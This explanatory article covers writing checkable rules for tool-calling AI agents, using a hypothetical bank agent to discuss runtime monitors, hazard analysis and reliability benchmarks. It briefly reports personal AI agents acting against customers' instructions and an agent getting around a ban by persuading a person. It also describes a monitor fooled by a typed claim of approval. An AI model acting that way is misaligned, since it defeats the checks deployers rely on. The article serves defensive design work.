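# Writing rules and examples against unacceptable outcomes that an AI agent's behaviour can be checked against

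## What it means for an agent's rule to be checkable

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop. Like a chatbot that only writes text, it can mislead people, but it can also move money, cancel an order or delete a file. An organisation that uses an agent therefore has to write down what the agent must never bring about. It usually wants to compare each action with these rules while the agent works and stop any action that breaks one, rather than only consult the rules after something has gone wrong. Some rules allow that comparison, but many that make sense to a human employee do not.

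### One request through the loop

*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an agent in much the same way and adds the observation, central to this subject, that running the model does nothing to the outside world. An ordinary program makes payments and changes records by reading the model's output and running a tool.

A bank makes this concrete. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which Amazon's cloud business published in August 2026, describes a hypothetical customer-service agent at a retail bank. (Dogwood is an open-source language for writing rules about agents, and AgentCore is Amazon's service for running them.) The agent has five tools:

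| Tool | What it does | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_identity` | Runs an extra identity check on the caller | account | verified: true or false |
| `initiate_transfer` | Moves funds between the customer's accounts | account, destination account, amount | confirmation |
| `issue_refund` | Reverses a disputed charge | account, charge ID, amount | refunded: true or false |
| `file_dispute` | Opens a dispute case | account, description | case ID |
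| `request_approval` | Asks a supervisor to approve a charge | charge ID | approved: true or false |

Suppose a customer writes in to move $2,000 from savings to checking.

1. The bank's software sends the model a bundle of text. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions that the bank wrote, covering procedures, tone and rules), a description of the five tools, and the customer's message.
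2. The model's output is a tool call: a structured request that names `verify_identity` and gives the account number. The software runs the tool.
3. The tool returns `verified: true`. The software adds this result to the text and runs the model again.
4. Now the output is a call to `initiate_transfer` with two account numbers and the amount. The software runs that too, the money moves, and a confirmation comes back.
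5. The model runs once more and produces a message telling the customer that the transfer is done. With no further tool call to run, the loop stops.

In step 4, there is a gap between the request to move $2,000 and the transfer itself. A check must run in that gap to prevent harm.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work for a particular use and is responsible for what it does there. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) distinguishes the deployer from the developer, who trains the model, and the user, who gives the agent its goal on a given occasion. The deployer writes the system prompt and connects the tools. It often knows more than the developer about the field where the agent works, which is a good reason for it to write the rules.

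Some rules concern more than one call, so checking them requires a way to tell which calls belong together. A session is a stretch of related activity whose history a rule can take into account. In Amazon's system, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the deployer's software attaches an ID to each request, and requests with the same ID share one history. The deployer chooses where a session begins and ends. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) suggests a single conversation, a multi-step task or a longer workflow. Each new session starts with an empty history, so if every chat is its own session, a customer who proved their identity in a morning chat counts as unverified in an afternoon one.

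### Outcomes, rules and checks

The bank does not want customers to lose money through its agent. Such a loss is an unacceptable outcome, a state of the world that the deployer never wants its agent to cause. Nobody can check a tool call directly against this outcome, because the loss appears in the account after the transfer, and a fraudulent request for $2,000 can have exactly the same fields as an honest one.

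The bank's compliance team writes rules about actions, six of which are in the post (R1 to R6, in order of appearance). R2 forbids a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for that same account within the previous 15 minutes. A check is any procedure that decides whether a particular transfer breaks the rule. For R2, it could be a program that searches the session's log for a `verify_identity` result with the right account number, the value `true` and a time within the 15-minute limit.

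It is easy to treat outcome, rule and check as the same thing, and they come apart in practice:

- The agent can keep the rule and still cause the loss. AWS gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, hallucinates a different account number and sends the money to a stranger. R2 covers only the account the money leaves. A wrong destination would pass, unless the transfer tool itself refuses accounts that belong to someone else.
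- The agent can break the rule and harm nobody. An unverified caller may well be the genuine customer. The bank still wants the block, since it cannot tell the genuine caller from the impostor without the verification.
- The check can stop a transfer that the rule permits. Say that the customer passes verification, loses the connection and comes back two minutes later in a new session. The log is empty and the transfer fails. This is a false block.
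- The check can let through a transfer that the rule forbids, which is a missed violation. R3 caps transfers at $50,000 in 12 hours. Two sessions of $30,000 each exceed the cap between them, and a check that adds up one session at a time will pass both.

These failures need different repairs. To catch the wrong destination account, the bank needs another rule rather than a better check for R2, because R2 does not mention destinations. The rule is adequate for the split transfers, but the checker lacks the information to apply it. AWS says that no rewording of a rule will make it enforce a cap on the total across sessions.

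### The definition

A rule is checkable if, before an action takes effect, the checker can decide from the facts available to it whether the action would break the rule. Each part of this definition excludes some rules that a bank might reasonably want.

A breach is decidable if, once the facts are known, there is a settled answer to whether the agent broke the rule. AWS gives the counterexample of a rule that the agent must do whatever is best for the customer's finances and show "sound professional judgment". Two experienced bankers who had read the whole file could disagree about whether a given transfer met that standard. A second model can still give an opinion, which may be useful, but there is no agreed answer to score it against. AWS advises putting such requirements into the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

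A rule can be decidable even when violations are hard to detect. R5 forbids filing a dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. Whether the description contains one is a matter of fact, even though software that searches free text for the number will sometimes get it wrong.

A rule is checkable only if the checker has the facts needed to apply it. Anyone with a calendar can apply the rule "no wire transfers on weekends or federal bank holidays", but the language Dogwood cannot express it because it has no day-of-week function or holiday calendar. Checkability therefore depends on the checker as well as the rule, and the same rule can be checkable at one bank but not at another. Deployers can often make a rule checkable by supplying the missing field, log or calendar. The source of a fact also matters. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing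 agentic workflows* contrasts a customer's tier, which arrives in a login token that the model cannot alter, with the arguments of a tool call, which the model produces.

A rule can be enforced only if the facts it depends on are available before the action takes effect. Whether a refund breaks the rule "Do not refund a charge that the customer really did make" has a definite answer, but the bank may not learn it from the merchant until weeks later. The bank can therefore audit compliance with the rule but cannot enforce it at the moment of the refund. Auditing is still useful, and Shavit and colleagues recommend that deployers give users a ledger of what the agent did. They sensibly add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval in advance.

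Duties don't fit the definition well. If the agent ought to open a dispute case and never does, there is no tool call to stop. The usual workaround is to make the duty a condition of a later action, for example by forbidding `issue_refund` until `file_dispute` has returned a case ID.

### Who does the checking

In a self-check, the agent judges whether it keeps a rule, either before or after acting. A second language model, called a model judge, can also read the rules and the proposed action and give a verdict. A runtime monitor is code outside the agent that intercepts each tool call and allows or blocks it by fixed rules. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing such code. Each rule in it specifies a triggering event, the conditions under which the rule applies, and what happens then, such as asking the user for confirmation or telling the model to re-examine its plan. Deployers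 can also combine these three kinds of check.

The idea of a separate check on every action is much older than language models. In a 1972 computer-security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data against a list of authorisations. He required that it be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues proposed related safeguards for AI agents, including human approval for high-stakes actions, outright bans on some actions, and a second AI system to monitor the first. They also warned that an agent might get around a hard-coded ban by using an allowed action, such as sending an email, to persuade a person to do the forbidden thing for it.

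Products followed within a few years. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced that customers could have each tool call evaluated outside the agent's code, under rules written in Cedar, an open-source permissions language on which Dogwood builds. In November, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, OpenShell, adopted Cedar too (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). The newest product is AWS Greenlight, described on 2 December and still in preview (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). It uses a language model to draft rules from a company's documents, and automated logic to find conflicts among those rules.

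### Measuring how reliably agents follow a policy

How much a deployer needs outside checks depends partly on how well agents follow written rules without them. The best-known tests of this come from the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. The tools enforce some of the policy, for instance by rejecting a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent has to follow other parts, such as the airline's baggage allowances, without that enforcement. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the only final state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and whether the agent's replies contain any required information.

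*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support, where the simulated customer also has tools. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through it. The benchmark has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks.

An average success rate hides something that a bank cares about, namely whether the agent does the same thing every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If testers run a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate is

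$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in four runs, a task scores 3/4 for *k* = 1, 3/6 for *k* = 2 and zero for *k* = 4. The older measure pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of the *k* attempts works. That suits programming, where a developer can throw away the failed attempts, but not banking, where the bank cannot throw away a wrong transfer.

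An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others scores 50% on pass^1, and so does an agent with even odds on every task. On pass^4, the first agent still scores 50%, but the second scores about 6%. The first is much easier to deploy because the bank can find out which requests it fails on and send those to people.

Real agents' success rates have tended to fall sharply as *k* grows. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. That model is long out of date, but the gap remained in July 2026. The top-ranked model on *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, was then Kimi-K3, which solved 87.62% of tasks at least once in three tries and 58.82% in all three.

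*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking benchmark to the family, close to the running case. It gives agents 97 customer-service tasks and 698 internal documents, which they must search for the bank's products, procedures and some of the tools. The best result in March 2026 was 25.52% on pass^1, and no agent exceeded 13.40% on pass^4. When the researchers gave agents the right documents, the best score rose to only 39.69%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

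None of these figures measures how often agents break rules. An agent that gives up on a legitimate request fails the task without violating anything. An agent can also break the policy and still score a success, which is more worrying for a deployer. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, but leaves the database correct. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found such errors in 47% of the airline conversations they reviewed, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones, though most did not prevent the agent from finishing the task. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because *SEATauBench* (2026) uses retail and airline tasks that other researchers corrected that year. The customers in the banking tasks make legitimate requests. *FraudBench* (2026)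 fills that gap by including callers who try to talk a bank's agent into something unsafe, so the right result may be a refusal or a call to a human colleague.

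## Deciding which outcomes are unacceptable in one use case

A deployer has to decide for itself what counts as a violation, whereas a benchmark's designers decide this in advance. Meetings about what could go wrong tend to produce either generalities ("the agent must not harm customers") or a list too long to use. Safety engineers use a more orderly method, starting from what people could lose and working back to the actions that could cause the loss. At the bank, those actions are calls to five tools.

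### From losses to tool calls

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from MIT that engineers use on systems including aircraft and self-driving cars. It is based on the observation that accidents often happen even when every component does its job. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how the Mars Polar Lander was lost. Its leg sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which was normal for those sensors, but the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. An agent can fail in the same way if it verifies a caller for one account and then moves money out of another, even though the identity check and the transfer tool both work.

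For the bank, the analysis goes like this:

1. List the losses. A loss is damage to anything that a stakeholder values, so the analysts write down who has a stake and what each of them values. Customers value their savings and their privacy. The bank values its own money and its licence. A merchant has a stake too, because a wrong refund takes back payment for goods that the customer received.
2. Turn the losses into hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The bank cannot stop a thief from turning up with a stolen password, but it can prevent a transfer from running for a caller it has not verified. "A transfer runs for an unverified caller" is therefore the hazard.
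3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Compliance staff write the rules, a supervisor approves charges, the agent calls tools, and the tools change accounts and return results.
4. Find the unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The agent's control actions are its tool calls.
5. Turn the hazards and unsafe actions around to get constraints, such as "no transfer runs unless the bank has verified the caller".
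6. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The model might invent an account number, or the identity tool might return an old result.

Leveson and Thomas say a hazard must be a state that nobody wants. "The agent can move money" is not a hazard, even though it could lead to a loss, because the bank gave the agent that ability on purpose. They also advise leaving the word "unsafe" out of a hazard, since the hazard is there to define it, and merging some hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. A deployer's list of unacceptable outcomes works best as a list of hazards rather than losses, because hazards are within the deployer's control and losses often aren't.

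Their advice on unsafe actions matters even more for checking. Each description should state the context that makes the action unsafe, not just the result. A program can't check for "The agent makes a transfer that robs a customer" before the money moves. It can check for "The agent calls `initiate_transfer` when the session holds no successful verification for that account", because it can look up the verification.

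Researchers have recently begun to use STPA on agents that call tools. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed a calendar agent that can read and change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Nobody attacked the agent and no tool malfunctioned. To protect the user's privacy, the team required that such emails contain nothing private unless the user authorises it. To give the other attendees timely news, they also required the agent to tell everyone promptly about every change. An analysis that considered only the user would probably have missed the second requirement.

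The drawback is that the analysis produces so many results. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to automate the analysis for a medical-records agent and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They could cut these down by random sampling for their experiment, but a hospital could not, because the sample might leave out the requirement that prevents a fatal dose. Their final policy had 88 requirements, 50 of which came from simply asking a model for rules. They set aside 31 of the 88, for example because the agent could not affect the matter or lacked the tools for it.

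A language model is therefore useful for producing candidates, but people still have to choose among them. It is also unclear how much STPA adds for agents. Leveson and Thomas report that it found everything older methods found, and more, but they teach the method, and the comparisons did not involve language models. Neither Doshi and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues compared their requirements with a list drawn up by experienced staff.

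### Four ways for a tool call to be unsafe

STPA searches for unsafe actions by asking the same four questions about each action. Here they are with a bank case for each:

- Could the agent act when it should not? It calls `issue_refund` for a charge that the customer has already had back. Wrong arguments belong here too, such as a refund of $900 on a charge of $90.
- Could it fail to act when it should? A customer reports a charge that she never made. The agent apologises, promises to look into it and never calls `file_dispute`, and the period for reporting the error runs out.
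- Could it act too early, too late or in the wrong order? The agent calls `issue_refund` for $1,800 and only then asks the supervisor for approval.
- Could it stop too soon or go on too long? This applies only to actions that last, and none of the bank's five tools starts one. Suppose that the bank adds a tool that freezes a suspicious payment until someone releases it. If the freeze ends before the investigation does, the money is gone, and if it continues after the bank has cleared the payment, the customer's rent goes unpaid.

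With five tools and three questions that apply, the bank has 15 boxes to fill in, few enough to go through by hand.

Failures to act are the easiest to overlook, because they leave no trace in the log of tool calls. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from banking. Some banks require customers who report an error by phone to confirm it in writing. Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, requires such a bank to tell the customer this during the call and give the address. An agent that files the dispute correctly but doesn't give the customer this information has broken the rule, and the customer can lose the right to a provisional refund. The paper tests seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields. The agents reached the right final result in 69% of runs, but in only 14% did they also meet all the requirements on how to get there. Some of those requirements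 are the benchmark's own, so not all of the other runs broke the law. Still, a deployer that lists only bad end states will miss many failures.

### Laws, staff manuals, incidents and the people affected

The law already forbids some outcomes. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated bank whose manual paraphrases EU law in 11 groups of rules, and recorded where the manual and the law differ. The law forbids telling a customer that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering. In some cases involving complex investments, the manual requires a refusal where the law requires only a warning. The €50 limit on fee refunds is the bank's own rule. A deployer should keep the same record so that it knows which limits it can relax when they annoy customers and which the law requires. The record should also include contracts with card networks or business clients.

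Procedures for human staff are the next place to look. The six rules in the running case come from a document that, according to AWS, the bank's compliance team already maintains for employees. Such documents contain years of experience, but they were written for people, so they don't prohibit things no clerk would do, such as issuing the same refund 400 times in an hour.

Past incidents show some of the unacceptable outcomes that the manuals take for granted and leave out. Hong and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on more than 34,000 Instagram accounts that followed an AI error, and the 2024 order that Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. For customer service, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) provides a useful starting list: cancelling or deleting something the customer did not ask for, refunding more than the customer paid, opening an account given only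 a name, and making an exception because the caller was upset or claimed authority. It also says that reading customers their own booking details is not a privacy breach, and that refusing a cancellation the policy forbids is correct behaviour.

Newer incidents can change what an old rule protects against. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that banks had detected customers' personal AI agents in their accounts. According to the Korean report *AI가 고객 계좌에 멋대로 접속⋯美은행 '비상'* (Kim, 2026), some of those agents apparently tried to act without regard to the customer's instructions. Such an agent, using the customer's credentials, may well pass the identity check in R2 and request a transfer the customer never wanted. The bank then needs an unacceptable outcome that covers what the customer wants, as well as one that covers who is asking.

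Finally, the deployer can ask the people affected. Customers, call-centre staff and the supervisors who will receive the approval requests know about failures that no manual describes.

### What the developer has already ruled out

Model developers publish usage policies against such things as fraud and weapons development, and train their models to refuse many of these requests whoever deploys them. The bank therefore gains little by repeating, for example, a ban on helping to build bombs.

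The developer does not know the bank's refund limit, which accounts belong to the same person, or that a certain customer is under investigation and must not find out. A general ban on fraud does not help much when a fraudulent request looks the same as an honest one. Training makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, as Hong and colleagues stress, so the bank may want its own check even for an outcome that the developer forbids.

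### Testing an outcome against the red-line properties

*AI red lines* (2025), written by members of a World Economic Forum expert council, proposes general limits like the developer's. It distinguishes red lines for uses, which bind people, from red lines for behaviours, which bind the AI system even when crossing them would better serve a person with a legitimate request. A good behavioural red line has three properties: the behaviour is well defined and measurable (clarity), a violation does severe harm that society plainly rejects (obvious unacceptability), and the line holds across contexts, places and times (universality).

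One example is the outcome "money leaves a customer's account on the instruction of someone whom the bank has not verified". It is clear once the bank defines verification, which R2 does. It is obviously unacceptable when the sum is someone's savings, but at $20 the harm is hardly severe. It is less universal, because a court can order a bank to pay out against the customer's wishes and countries differ on what proves identity.

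The outcome "the agent refunds more than $2,500", which R1 forbids, is clear but fails the other two tests. A refund of $2,600 would shock nobody outside the bank.

A deployer is writing for one context, so it can do without universality, but it still needs clarity. The other two properties are still useful for sorting outcomes. An outcome that comes close to having all three probably deserves an absolute ban, while one that has only clarity is a business limit that the bank may raise next year. Not all of the Forum's own candidates have all three properties. The Forum acknowledges that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, and that the law on defamation and discrimination varies from place to place.

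The Forum's red lines are also meant to be hard to comply with, requiring much more than a simple output filter, so that they push safety engineering forward. This requirement makes sense for the Forum but not for a bank, which should welcome a simple filter if it prevents one of the bank's unacceptable outcomes.

### Ranking by severity, reversibility and likelihood

STPA gives a deployer part of a ranking. Each unsafe action traces back to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so once the stakeholders have ranked the losses, the hazards and unsafe actions can be ranked in the same order. STPA is a worst-case method by design and leaves out how likely each hazard is, so the deployer has to add that.

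Reversibility deserves separate treatment from severity because it determines how useful a check after the fact is. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives this as the reason for intervening before an action executes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, counts refunds, cancellations and changes to records as irreversible, and faults an agent that carries one out without a clear sign that the customer wants it. A bank can make finer distinctions. It can undo a transfer between two accounts of the same customer in minutes, but if a customer has already spent a refund, it has to collect the money as a debt. It cannot undo the disclosure of a Social Security number to a stranger.

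The treatment then follows fairly directly:

- If an outcome is severe or hard to undo and the bank never has a good reason to bring it about, it should ban the action absolutely.
- If the same action is sometimes right, someone who can see more than the agent should approve it.
- If one instance is tolerable and many are not, a limit on number or total is enough.

Deployers are more tempted to overuse approval than any other treatment. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop reading them. In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) suggest keeping a register that links each of the agent's capabilities to a risk and a concrete scenario, and marks the few risks that always go to a person for approval.

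Likelihood mostly determines where to set the thresholds and what to build first. Even a low error rate can produce regular errors at high volume. An agent that issues 2,000 refunds a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong will make an error about every five days.

The bank's refund rules combine all three treatments. R1 bans refunds above $2,500, and R6 requires a supervisor's approval above $500. Up to $500 the agent may act alone, but R4 allows it only three attempts per account in an hour. R1 also confines refunds to eight hours a day, so someone who tricked the agent could get it to issue about 24 refunds of $500 on one account, or $12,000 a day, without any supervisor knowing. The bank should work out how much its rules still permit, even if it may find that amount acceptable.

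### The bank's list

Worked through in this way, the bank's case comes down to six outcomes:

| Unacceptable outcome | Can the bank undo it? | Treatment | Rules so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money leaves an account on the instruction of someone whom the bank has not verified for that account | Sometimes | Ban | R2 |
| Money reaches an account that the customer does not own or did not choose | Rarely, once a stranger has it | Ban | none |
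| The bank refunds a charge that it does not owe, or more than the charge | With effort | Approval, cap and limit | R1, R4, R6 |
| A mistaken or fraudulent series of transfers moves a large sum before anyone notices | Sometimes | Limit | R3 |
| A Social Security number ends up in a dispute file | Only until someone reads it | Ban | R5 |
| A customer reports a wrong charge and the bank has no dispute case for it | Until the deadline passes | Duty to act | none |

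Two of the six outcomes, the second and the sixth, have no rule. A transfer tool that rejects other people's accounts would not fully prevent the second, because a personal AI agent could still move money between the customer's own accounts unasked. To stop that, the bank might require the customer to confirm each transfer in its app. The sixth is a failure to act, so there may be no tool call to block.

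R1 also confines refunds to business hours, a restriction that doesn't trace to any of the six outcomes in the table. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe action that traces to no hazard as a sign that a hazard may be missing. Perhaps the bank wants staff at their desks when a refund goes wrong. If so, it should write that down. If nobody remembers the reason, the restriction may only be inconveniencing customers.

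### Harms that nobody listed

A list of this kind will always miss something. The Forum does not intend its list to be exhaustive, and STPA has the same problem. Leveson and Thomas hold that their four types cover every way an action can be unsafe, but a team still has to think of the contexts. A team that filled in all 15 boxes in 2023 would probably not have considered that a caller might be the customer's own AI agent.

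The usual way to guard against unforeseen harms is to list what the agent may do and block everything else (default-deny). Such harms can then happen only through permitted actions. The bank partly does this by giving its agent only five tools. The agent has no tool for closing an account, so even a persuasive caller cannot get it to close one. Default-deny works best for agents with a narrow range of tasks. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found only five with general rules precise enough to verify. All five concerned agents with a fixed range of tasks, for which someone can list the permitted actions in advance.

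The drawback of a list of permissions is that a gap in it turns away a customer with a reasonable request, where a gap in a list of bans would let a harm through. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy for their calendar agent that blocks all email once the agent has read the calendar. This stops private details from leaking, but the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so it can no longer tell anyone that a meeting has moved. Kim reports that American banks are considering read-only access for customers' personal agents, which would prevent all transfers, including those the customers want.

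It is hard to say how much usefulness a deployer loses in practice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the trade-off as a recurring one. Hong and colleagues found no loss of usefulness when code blocked forbidden tool calls. With GPT-5 as an in-car assistant, task success rose from 59% to 72%, possibly because the error messages led the model to try a permitted alternative. But their code enforced specific prohibitions on tasks that the tools could already handle, so the result is encouraging for bans but provides little evidence about customers whose requests nobody thought to permit. To measure that loss, a bank has to count wrongly refused requests separately from violations, as Huyut does.

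Permissions do not replace the list of harms either. The dangerous calls at the bank are `initiate_transfer` and `issue_refund`. The bank has every reason to permit both, and only the list of harms can specify under what conditions. The two lists work better together if the agent can hand a blocked customer over to someone else. Huyut's simulated agent can escalate a case to a supervisor. The agent in the AWS example can ask a supervisor to approve a charge but has no tool for handing over a conversation. Adding one would probably make strict permissions much easier for customers to tolerate.

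## Writing each rule so that it can be checked

The bank's list of unacceptable outcomes describes things going wrong in the world, while a check needs a sentence about tool calls. AWS gives six such sentences for the retail bank, slightly reworded here:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| R1 | The agent may issue refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, and only up to $2,500. |
| R2 | The agent may not start a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for that account in the last 15 minutes. |
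| R3 | The agent may not make a transfer that brings the total for the past 12 hours above $50,000. |
| R4 | The agent may attempt at most three refunds on the same account within one hour. |
| R5 | The agent may not file a dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. |
| R6 | A refund of more than $500 needs a supervisor's approval of that charge within the preceding 30 minutes. |

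They look simple, but each of them settles several questions that a first draft usually leaves open.

### The parts of a checkable rule

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* lists three elements a rule needs: who may act, what they may do, and when. For an agent that acts many times in a session, "when" covers several decisions, so it helps to split the list into eight parts.

- Who. A permission that names nobody applies to everyone who can reach the tool. R1 is a permission of this kind, which is harmless while the bank has one agent. If the bank later connects a marketing agent to the same tools, that agent can issue refunds too. A prohibition that names nobody is safer, because it binds future agents as well.
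- Which tool. "Do not pay out money" could refer to `issue_refund`, `initiate_transfer` or both. A checker that guesses wrong will block honest transfers or let bad refunds through.
- Which argument, and its limit. R1 compares the `amount` argument with 2,500. If the tool counts in cents, the same number stops every refund above $25. R5 needs a limit too, because software that searches text for Social Security numbers reports how confident it is. The bank's document gives no threshold, so AWS's translation tool used its default of 0.2.
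- The time window. No program can compare a time with "recently". AWS's windows also slide, which means that R3 always looks at the 12 hours before the current transfer. A daily limit that resets at midnight works differently, since it would allow $50,000 at 23:50 and another $50,000 at 00:10. A bank that does want a reset has to say so and use another control for now. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists windows tied to the clock among Dogwood's planned features.
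- The key, meaning the field that ties counted events together. "Three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account. R4 names the account, so a customer with four accounts gets 12 attempts an hour. R3 names no key at all, and its translation adds up every transfer in the session, whichever account the money leaves.
- Attempt or completed outcome. R2 needs a verification that came back as `true`. If it needed only an attempt, a caller who failed the identity check would satisfy it. For caps, AWS considers it safer to count attempts, since transfers sent at the same moment can slip past a cap on completed ones. This can produce false blocks. If a customer asks for $60,000, is refused under R3 and settles for $20,000, her attempts add up to $80,000 and R3 refuses her again.
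- The boundary case. "More than three" and "at least three" differ by one action. R3 allows a total of exactly $50,000 and blocks $50,001.
- The exception. In AWS's engine a prohibition overrides any permission, so an exception has to be part of the prohibition that it lifts. Suppose that the bank writes "no refunds above $500" as a prohibition and then, as a separate permission, "the agent may issue larger refunds that a supervisor has approved". The permission has no effect.

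Courts have had to deal with bad boundaries too. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a US Supreme Court case about a law that required people to file "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the court held them to the literal deadline even though the drafters had obviously made a mistake. Some judges dissented, and other courts have set aside the letter of a rule when the result seemed bad enough. Software that enforces a rule will apply such a mistake every time.

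Even the word "attempt" needs a definition. In its post about the retail bank, AWS counts every call the agent issues, including those the engine denies. But AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* says that the session log has a `request` entry for each authorised call and an `error` entry for each denied one, and the translation of R4 counts only `request` entries. Suppose R1 has just stopped three refunds of $2,600 on one account, and the agent now tries a correct refund of $90. R4 blocks this refund as the fourth attempt if denied calls count, but allows it as the first if they don't. The bank should decide which it wants, write that into R4 and test the rule.

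### R4 and R6, from first draft to final wording

Suppose that the bank's first draft of R4 had been "The agent should try to avoid issuing too many refunds."

1. *The agent must not issue too many refunds.* "Should try to avoid" leaves it unclear whether the rule forbids anything.
2. *The agent must not issue more than three refunds.* Three are now allowed and the fourth is not. But without a window, a customer who has had three refunds can never have another.
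3. *The agent must not issue more than three refunds within one hour.* This is checkable, but with no key it covers all refunds together. If a session covers several customers, the first three use up the allowance for everyone.
4. *The agent must not issue more than three refunds on the same account within one hour.* The bank could have chosen another key. Counting by charge would stop repeated refunds of one purchase, but would let someone work through 50 purchases. Counting by caller would need a field that `issue_refund` doesn't have.
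5. *The agent must not attempt more than three refunds on the same account within one hour.* A series of failed refunds suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop or that someone is probing the limits, so the bank wants to count those as well.

The final version will sometimes block an honest request. If a hotel charges a customer five times for one stay, the customer can get three of the four extra charges back at once but has to wait for the last one. The bank may well accept that, but it should know about it before the customer calls.

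For R6, the first draft might be "Large refunds need manager approval." It is easy to replace "large" with "more than $500", but harder to make "manager approval" checkable, as an example from Google Cloud shows. Google sells a checker called semantic governance, which uses a language model to compare each proposed tool call with constraints written in plain language. In the example, a company forbids its marketing agent to launch a campaign without explicit manager approval. An employee asks for a launch, and the checker finds no approval in the conversation and denies the call. The employee then writes that a vice-president has reviewed the brief and approved the $50,000 budget. The checker accepts this message as documented approval and allows the launch.

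Google presents this as a correct result, and for trusted employees it may be good enough. At a bank, anybody who wants a refund can type that a manager has approved it. The rule therefore has to say what counts as approval:

1. *The agent must not refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval.* A caller could still satisfy this by claiming to have approval.
2. *The agent must not refund more than $500 unless `request_approval` has returned `approved: true`.* Now the approval has to come from a tool result, which the caller can't write. But the approval of a $600 hotel bill would also unlock a $2,000 refund for a laptop.
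3. *The agent must not refund more than $500 unless `request_approval` has returned `approved: true` for the same charge.* This ties the approval to the purchase, though it could still be hours old.
4. *The agent must not refund more than $500 unless `request_approval` has returned `approved: true` for the same charge within the past 30 minutes.* This is R6 in full.

R6 still has gaps. `request_approval` takes only a charge ID, so the supervisor doesn't approve a specific amount. Each approval also lasts half an hour, during which the agent could refund the same charge more than once. AWS uses a stricter rule for a private bank whose agent trades securities, with each approval covering a single trade. The retail bank could add a similar limit to R6. It should also tell its supervisors that their approval doesn't override R1, so a $3,000 refund will fail even if they approve it.

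### The drafting advice of Google and Amazon

Google's checker is a model judge, while AWS translates written rules into code. Their drafting advice is nonetheless very similar. Both want exact limits and words that match the names and descriptions of the tools. Google's reason is that a language model, too, does better with hard numbers than with ideas like "reasonable". Both companies publish examples of bad constraints:

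| Bad constraint | Source | Why it fails | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Allow access to the refund tool" | AWS | It doesn't say who gets access. | Name the user, such as `refund-agent`. |
| "Allow users to access data" | AWS | "Access" could mean reading, changing or deleting, and "data" could be anything. | Allow users to view patient records. |
| "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" | AWS | People disagree about what is reasonable. | Allow transfers of less than $10,000. |
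| Let administrators update insurance coverage | AWS | It has no conditions, so it covers policies that have lapsed. | Require an active policy and one of two coverage types. |
| "Allow when A or B and C" | AWS | It has two readings. | Add brackets. |
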